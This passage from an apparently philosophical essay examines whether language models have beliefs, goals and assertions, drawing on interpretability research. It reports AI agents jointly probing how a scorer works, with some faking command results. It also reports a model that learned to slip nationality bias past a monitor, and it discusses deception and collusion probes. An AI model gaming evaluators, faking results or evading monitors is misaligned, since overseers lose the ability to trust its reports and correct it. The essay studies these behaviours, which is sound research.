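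This supports METR's account over its rivals, at least for the joint effort. It is less clear why each of the roughly 700 agents took part. METR found that agents joined because they expected the research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which is hard to explain if each wanted only to pass. However, agents often recruited others that had little of their budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and these recruits had less to lose.

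The records have limits. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. Around 7% of the transcripts contained faked results of commands, although METR found only small tests of this kind. The agents recorded in the transcripts didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it. That makes the reasoning better evidence of what they believed than if they had written it for the scorer.

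A controlled experiment would be better still. It would give the same tasks to new agents, convince them that the scorer checks only the final answer, and test whether they still try to find out how it works. If they did not, that would strongly support METR's interpretation. But METR had no way to query the main model involved. Attention to Hugging Face fell after the search turned up nothing useful about the scorer, but many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, so the decline is weak evidence about their motive.

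### Producing a sentence and asserting it

A system can produce a sentence without asserting it, as the Frege point shows. If S displays "The window is open", it may be answering Ann's question, completing a story or repeating an example from its manual. This limits the advantage that reports and recorded reasoning seem to have over other behaviour because they are in words.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that an entity must meet two requirements to make assertions. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, meaning they are supposed to fit how things are. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, since it is supposed to continue a false text as readily as a true one. Further training for correctness may give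 its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still fails the second requirement.

The requirement about sanctions is open to question, because a dying man can assert something although nobody will ever be able to hold it against him. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he has long belonged to a practice in which others could hold his assertions against him. AI agents might also come to meet the requirement among themselves. The agents METR studied developed conventions for claiming and vetoing work, and recruiters pressed others to honour their commitments. But METR reports pressure rather than penalties, and it is unclear whether any agent that broke its word lost the others' trust.

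Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, S wouldn't have expressed the proposition that the window is open, let alone asserted it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that such outputs are literally meaningless, but proposes that people treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe and can learn from them much as they learn from an instrument.

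Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for the idea that language models only pass on human content. A model can introduce a new name for a new thing, and it isn't obvious how the name could get its reference from texts in which it never occurred. The reference is easy to explain if the model has attitudes of its own, and interpretationism makes it easy for a model to have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject that premise. So whether a model's sentences mean anything depends partly on whether we should ascribe intentions to it, and our evidence for those intentions consists largely of the sentences. Davidson would have expected this, since he thought an interpreter had to work out what a speaker means, believes and wants together.

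Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether a model's replies are actions performed for reasons. When Ben asks Ann whether the window is open, for example, she answers because she wants to help him and believes it is open. A reply prompted by a false belief would still be an action of this kind, but one that merely resembled what people usually say next would not.

We can use a model's outputs as evidence without settling any of this, just as we can use a barometer's reading to support a forecast although the barometer asserts nothing. For the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Such a number could help us decide between the two interpretations of S, whether or not S had asserted it.

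Accusing S of lying requires more, because on most accounts a liar must assert something. Suppose S tells Ann that the window is shut, while its decisions and its other reports fit only the belief that the window is open. S has misinformed her. But if Butlin and Viebahn are right that only something that can be sanctioned can make assertions, and S can't be sanctioned, then S hasn't lied to her.

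## Looking for contents, beliefs and goals inside language models

Behaviour can fit two interpretations of S equally well, as in the three-world example, so one might hope to choose between them by looking inside S. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets this as a goal for research. He wants a program that takes a full description of what an AI system is computing and produces a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. He calls this *thought logging*. His example is a chess program, but a simple log for S might look like this:

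- *Goal*: the room is cooler.
- *Judgment (probability 0.8)*: if I open the window, the room will be cooler.
- *Goal*: I open the window.
- *Action*: I open the window.

This format assumes that different attitudes can have the same content. "I open the window" appears after "if" in the second line and after "Goal" in the third. Chalmers describes intending to eat lunch as an attitude to the proposition *I eat lunch soon*, but he allows in a footnote that an intention may be an attitude to an action, and he extends his term "generalized propositional attitude" to cover such cases. On that view, the third line could read "Goal: to open the window". So thought logging doesn't require shared contents, but it would be much easier with them, because researchers could build one decoder for contents and another for attitudes instead of a separate content decoder for each attitude.

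Goals are harder to find than beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes two principles for working out what an internal state represents. One is that a state represents what it carries *information* about, so a state that cats regularly cause may represent cats. The other is that what a state represents depends on its *use*, which is what it leads the system to do. The first principle suits beliefs, since S's belief that the window is open should usually occur when the window is open. But S's goal of having the window open will often be most active when the window is shut, so researchers have to find the goal by looking at what the state leads S to do.

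### From a list of concepts to a proposition

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, for each word or part of a word. Chalmers recounts that in 2024 researchers trained a second network to redescribe Claude 3 Sonnet's activations using 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

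This gives a list of active concepts, and Russell's problem was that a list is not a proposition. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

A more recent method has the same limitation. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a way to turn part of a model's activity into words before the model has written anything. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they find the direction of activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. The words whose directions are most active form a readable list. This part of the activity accounts for only 6–7% of the total variation, but swapping one concept for another within it decisively changes what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether this part of the activity also records who does what to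 whom.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?*. They note that "the model plans to deceive the user" contains the same concepts as "the user plans to deceive the model". Their test sentences swapped roles in the same way. For example, a doctor treated someone in some sentences and was treated in others. They also varied the word order so that the doctor's role couldn't be inferred from position.

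They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's activity. The probes identified the roles almost perfectly from the full activations of three open models, but they did worse from the readable part alone than from a random part of the same size. Removing the most active directions in the readable part specifically impaired the handling of roles in only one of the three models.

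So these models represent who does what, but mostly outside the part that people can read as words. Someone who used the readable part to monitor a model's plans might see that a plan involved deception but not who was to deceive whom.

### Whether binding is predication

Early work on decoding whole propositions used very small worlds. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes for propositions about, for example, how much of a coloured liquid a certain beaker holds. The method paired each proposition with the activations for the words that introduced the beaker. It requires a list of candidate propositions in advance, but a thought log should also include thoughts that nobody anticipated.

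In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) took a step towards this by building propositions out of parts. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model short texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they aimed to recover the propositions that Greg works as a nurse and that Laura works as a physicist.

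Their method relies on an earlier finding that the activation for a name or an attribute is roughly a sum of two parts:

- activation for "Greg" = a part for the word "Greg" + a mark for the first pair
- activation for "nurse" = a part for the word "nurse" + a matching mark for the first pair

If researchers swap the marks on "Greg" and "Laura", the model answers as though Greg were the physicist. To find where these marks lie, Feng and colleagues first moved them to their midpoint, which reduced the probability of the right answer to chance, 0.5. They then looked for a change x to the name and a change y to the attribute that together raised this probability, F(x, y). The mixed second derivative of F measures how much the effect of x depends on y, so it shows which changes work together. They then used separate probes to pick out the names, countries, jobs and foods, and matched each attribute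 to the name with the most similar mark.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences, but the method also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, where it scored within 10% of prompting the model for the answers. When a malicious instruction in the text, a hidden trigger or gender bias made the model answer wrongly, the propositions they decoded were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. The model seems to keep a record of what a text says even when its output differs from that record, so the record can't consist in the output.

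However, it is doubtful that this *binding* of names to attributes is predication. The researchers supplied the predicates themselves. Each kind of attribute went with one predicate, so once the probes had found "nurse" and matched it to "Greg", the researchers could infer "works as". The method also matches every job it finds to some name and can't represent negation. Given "Greg is not a nurse", it would presumably still return the proposition that Greg works as a nurse.

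The marks may also record something much simpler than a predication. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) locates binding in a part of the activity that encodes the order in which things appear. Adding the right vector to the activation for the first item made the model more likely to answer with the attribute of the fourth. Such a mark would show that an item and an attribute go together, but not how they are related, just as matching numbers on a coat and a cloakroom ticket don't show whether the person with the ticket owns the coat.

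Binding therefore solves only part of Russell's problem. It can distinguish Greg the nurse from Laura the nurse, but "Jason loves Patty" also requires a relation and a record of who loves whom. The full activations in Dawlah and colleagues' experiment did contain that record. It seems reasonable to say that binding helps a model represent predications, without treating the two as the same thing.

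A model may also not keep all these records active at once. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes of Llama-3.1-70B's activations for the final word found no consistent record of what was in all seven boxes after a series of changes. The model may work out what is in a box only when the prompt requires it. If so, a log of what is active at one moment would omit much that the model could report when prompted. This needn't count against ascribing beliefs to it, since most of Ann's beliefs are also inactive while she does her accounts.

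### Truth and "not"

To find what a model accepts, rather than just what it has read, researchers have looked for a direction in its activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Such a direction should still work when a statement contains "not". It may fail to, because a probe can learn something else that happens to match truth in its training examples. Suppose the window is open and the door is shut:

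| Sentence | Is it true? | Is it affirmative? | Is the thing it mentions open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The window is open" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The door is open" | No | Yes | No |
| "The window is not open" | No | No | Yes |
| "The door is not open" | Yes | No | No |

If researchers train a probe only on the first two sentences, it may learn whether the thing mentioned is open. This always matches the truth of sentences without "not" and never matches the truth of sentences with it. The probe may also learn a mixture. Suppose it gives weight *a* to whether the sentence is true and weight *b* to whether the thing is open, counting each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1. True and false affirmative sentences then score *a* + *b* and −(*a* + *b*), while true and false negative ones score *a* − *b* and −(*a* − *b*). If the weights are equal, true and false negations both score 0, and if *b* is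 larger, false negations score higher than true ones.

One could instead require only that the probe give opposite answers to a sentence and its negation. This rules out the last column of the table but still allows the column for being affirmative, which has nothing to do with truth. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) cites work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann which finds that tests of belief can be fragile if they rely on coherence alone. In the example, researchers need to require both that the probe get the affirmative sentences right and that it reverse its answer when "not" is added.

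A probe that passes this test may still track what people usually write, if all the truths in its training examples are also things people usually write. That isn't a reason to think models lack beliefs. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that whether they have them is largely an empirical question, because systems can often achieve their other goals better by tracking the truth.

Passing the test wouldn't settle the dispute between Geach and Brentano about negation. A model could work out the same answers whether it stored the truth of the whole negative sentence or the truth of the affirmative part together with a mark for "not". The probe also wouldn't find goals, since when Ann intends to open a shut window, she knows that "the window is open" is false.

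### A blue cup and a red one

The best evidence that a model can reuse one content comes from stories about what characters believe. Steele and colleagues gave language models stories in which, for example, a character believes that a red cup is blue, and asked about both the character's belief and reality. They searched for a small part of the models' activity that would change the answer when copied from one story into another. If copying this part from a story about a red cup changes the answer from "blue" to "red", that part seems to carry the colour.

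The part of the model that controlled which colour a character believed the cup to be also controlled the cup's real colour, with 89–95% of the effect it had on the belief. Steele and colleagues call this part a *value slot*. It holds a colour without marking whether the cup really is that colour or somebody believes it is. That difference lies in a separate part, the *router*, which is active when the question comes and selects which colour the model gives. The router for belief had little effect on answers about reality, and vice versa. These results held in models from three families.

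Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extended this to paintings, past times and hypothetical situations. They trained a router on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. To measure how well it transferred, they used the index

(effect on other contexts − effect of a random part) ÷ (effect on its own context − effect of a random part).

An index of 0 means the router did no better than a random part of the same size, and 1 means it worked as well as it did on its own kind of context. The researchers set 0.7 as the threshold for success in advance, and the averages for three small models were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89. The models didn't separate belief from the other contexts any more sharply than they separated those from one another, although formal semantics treats belief as a special case.

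The slot holds only "blue", so it resembles a neutral content under several moods but is just a shared part, like the word "butter" on the shopper's list and the detective's list. Castañeda and Hanks can accept that judging and intending share such parts, and Hornsby can accept that the same action occurs in a prediction and an intention, but they deny that the two attitudes share a complete proposition. The attitudes in these stories also belong to the characters, not to the model, and the main comparisons include no intentions. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the model itself has beliefs.

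Another of their results matters for comparing beliefs with plans. They gave a model a rule that blue and green things go to one person and red and brown things go to another. Changing one part of the model's internal activity always changed the colour it reported but never changed who got the object. Changing a different part always changed who got the object, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. A second model showed a weaker version of this pattern, and a third couldn't apply the rule at all.

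So a model may use one representation to report a content and another to reason with it. If a decoder trained on a model's reports didn't work on its plans, that wouldn't show that beliefs and intentions have different contents, because the decoder might also fail on beliefs that the model was using in its reasoning.

### Changing a belief and training a goal

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and see what else changes. In a 2022 experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers disrupted a model's activations for "the Eiffel Tower", so it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. When they altered the part of the network that mattered most, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

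This is how a belief should affect practical reasoning. But the change was fragile, because the altered model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The advice also shows only that the new content could serve as a premise about means, not that a goal could have the same content.

It is at least as hard to tell whether training has given a model a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training data rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically.

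The model might have the goal of getting information past the monitor, or it might just have learned to write critically about some nationalities, with no representation of the monitor or of what the summary would achieve. Smith and colleagues think the second more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation. One test would be to convince the model that the reader ignores tone and looks only at the figures. The model should then look for another means if its critical language serves a goal, but keep writing critically if the language is just a habit.

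This test changes a belief to reveal a goal, so it works only if the researchers can tell that the belief has changed. A method for finding beliefs without already assuming what the model wants would help greatly.

### What a charge of deception requires

Suppose S tells Ann that the window is shut when it is open. Smith and colleagues define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. By this definition, S deceives Ann only if it is trying to make her believe that the window is shut for some further purpose. To show that S was lying rather than mistaken, we would also have to show that it believed the window was open.

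The charge therefore involves both a belief and a goal, and the same content recurs. S says that the window is shut, believes that it isn't, and has the goal that Ann believe that it is. Someone who holds that intentions are directed at actions can describe the goal as an intention *to make Ann believe that the window is shut*. But that description still contains the proposition that the window is shut, so a decoder of goals would also have to recover a proposition.

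Smith and colleagues compare the possible cases with deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because it has learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs because of what he thinks his opponent will believe. We can learn more about the dog by seeing whether it changes its approach when its owner is clearly sceptical. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice seems more like the dog than the poker player, since it needn't be trying to get Alice to believe anything.

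Role-play makes both attitudes harder to identify. Since models usually act as honest assistants, researchers often get them to say false things by giving them a fictional scenario. A model that plays a dishonest salesman may say false things without any goal of misleading the user, just as an actor doesn't try to deceive the audience. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt which seems to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. If the prompt convinces S that an open window is shut, S is mistaken rather than lying when it says the window is shut.

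Smith and colleagues consider looking only for statements that a model believes to be false. This would avoid the question of the model's goals, but researchers would still have to identify its beliefs. Researchers could also use the model's written reasoning to label examples. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. Chalmers is more doubtful, and cites evidence that models often misstate the reasons for their answers.

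These difficulties affect how much we can learn from a detector's score. The forum post *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* reports that earlier probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses in a 70-billion-parameter model, with scores from 0.96 to 0.999. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the post's own test, on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe for detecting agents instructed to collude scored about 0.60 to 0.66, and only 0.55 to 0.60 on scenarios it hadn't seen in training.

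The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier results. But even a perfect score would be hard to interpret. Agents told to collude may be following instructions or playing a part, and a probe could separate them from other agents by detecting either of these, without detecting any intention to deceive.

### An experiment with plans

A direct test would ask whether a decoder for what a model *accepts* also works on what it *plans*. Suppose S controls a simulated window, blind and fan, and Ben can operate them too. The experiment could go like this:

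1. Give S evidence about what it or Ben will do by noon, and check with questions and bets that S accepts the conclusions. Train a decoder to recover from S's activations who will do what, including who will *not* do something.
2. Give S an aim, such as a cooler room, and let it work out a plan that the instructions don't mention. Check that S really adopts the plan, by seeing whether it tries another way when its first attempt fails.
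3. Apply the decoder to the plans without retraining it, and before S has written them down. Otherwise the decoder might succeed just by recognising the words.
4. Replace the content and leave the attitude alone, for example by exchanging the window for the blind. Then do the reverse, and try to turn a forecast about the window into a plan to open it.

S would need to have the belief without the plan in some runs and the plan without the belief in others, because otherwise the decoder might be reading a belief that came along with the plan. In a run like the pollen case, S could plan to keep the window shut while learning that a faulty timer will probably make S open it anyway. In a run like the swollen frame case, S could plan to open the window while knowing that the motor works only half the time.

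The four views suggest different results:

| View | What should happen with S's plans |
|---|---|
| One neutral predication underlies both attitudes | The decoder recovers the whole content, including who acts, and replacing that content changes forecasts and plans in the same way |
| Judging and intending join the parts differently | The decoder recovers S, opening and the window, but fails to recover how S is joined to opening the window |
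| Intentions are directed at actions | The decoder recovers opening the window, and replacing S with Ben changes S's forecasts but not its ordinary plans |
| Intending is a form of believing | The decoder recovers the whole content, a test for acceptance also succeeds, and weakening the acceptance weakens the plan |

None of these predictions follows strictly from the philosophical views, because those views concern what thoughts are, and the same thought could be encoded in many ways. If a single switch turned forecasts into plans, Castañeda could say that it exchanges one copula for the other. If the decoder found a representation of S in every plan, Hornsby could answer that S features centrally in its own instructions, so the representation is always active. If the decoder failed to transfer, the result would also be ambiguous unless the researchers had trained it on beliefs that S was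 using in its reasoning, since the colour-sorting experiment found different representations for reporting and reasoning.

It would help to include questions. S could consider whether it *will* open the window in some runs and whether *to* open it in others. If only the question of whether *to* open it shared a mark with plans, the practical difference would exist before S was committed to anything, as Schmitz argued. The case with the unreliable motor would be the best test of the view that intending is believing. If S kept trying to open the window while failing the test for accepting that it will open it, that would count against the simple version of the view. Marušić and Schwenkler would then expect S to accept that it will open the window *if the motor works*, which the researchers could also test.

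Steele and colleagues already provide much of the method, including a way to alter contents and contexts separately and a measure of transfer. But their test of belief against reality uses reports of what a character believes and doesn't test whether the model acts on anything. None of the other experiments by Feng, Dawlah and their colleagues compares the contents of a model's own beliefs with those of its own plans either.

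Even complete success wouldn't prove that S has beliefs or intentions. S might be working out what a helpful assistant in its position would predict and do, and the decoder could then be reading the assistant's attitudes, as Steele and colleagues read a character's. An interpretationist may think this makes little difference if S reliably acts as the assistant would, but someone who thinks attitudes require consciousness won't be satisfied. The result also wouldn't settle how Ann thinks. People describe their predictions and plans in much the same words, so a network that learns from their texts might use one code for both even if human judgments and intentions have different contents.
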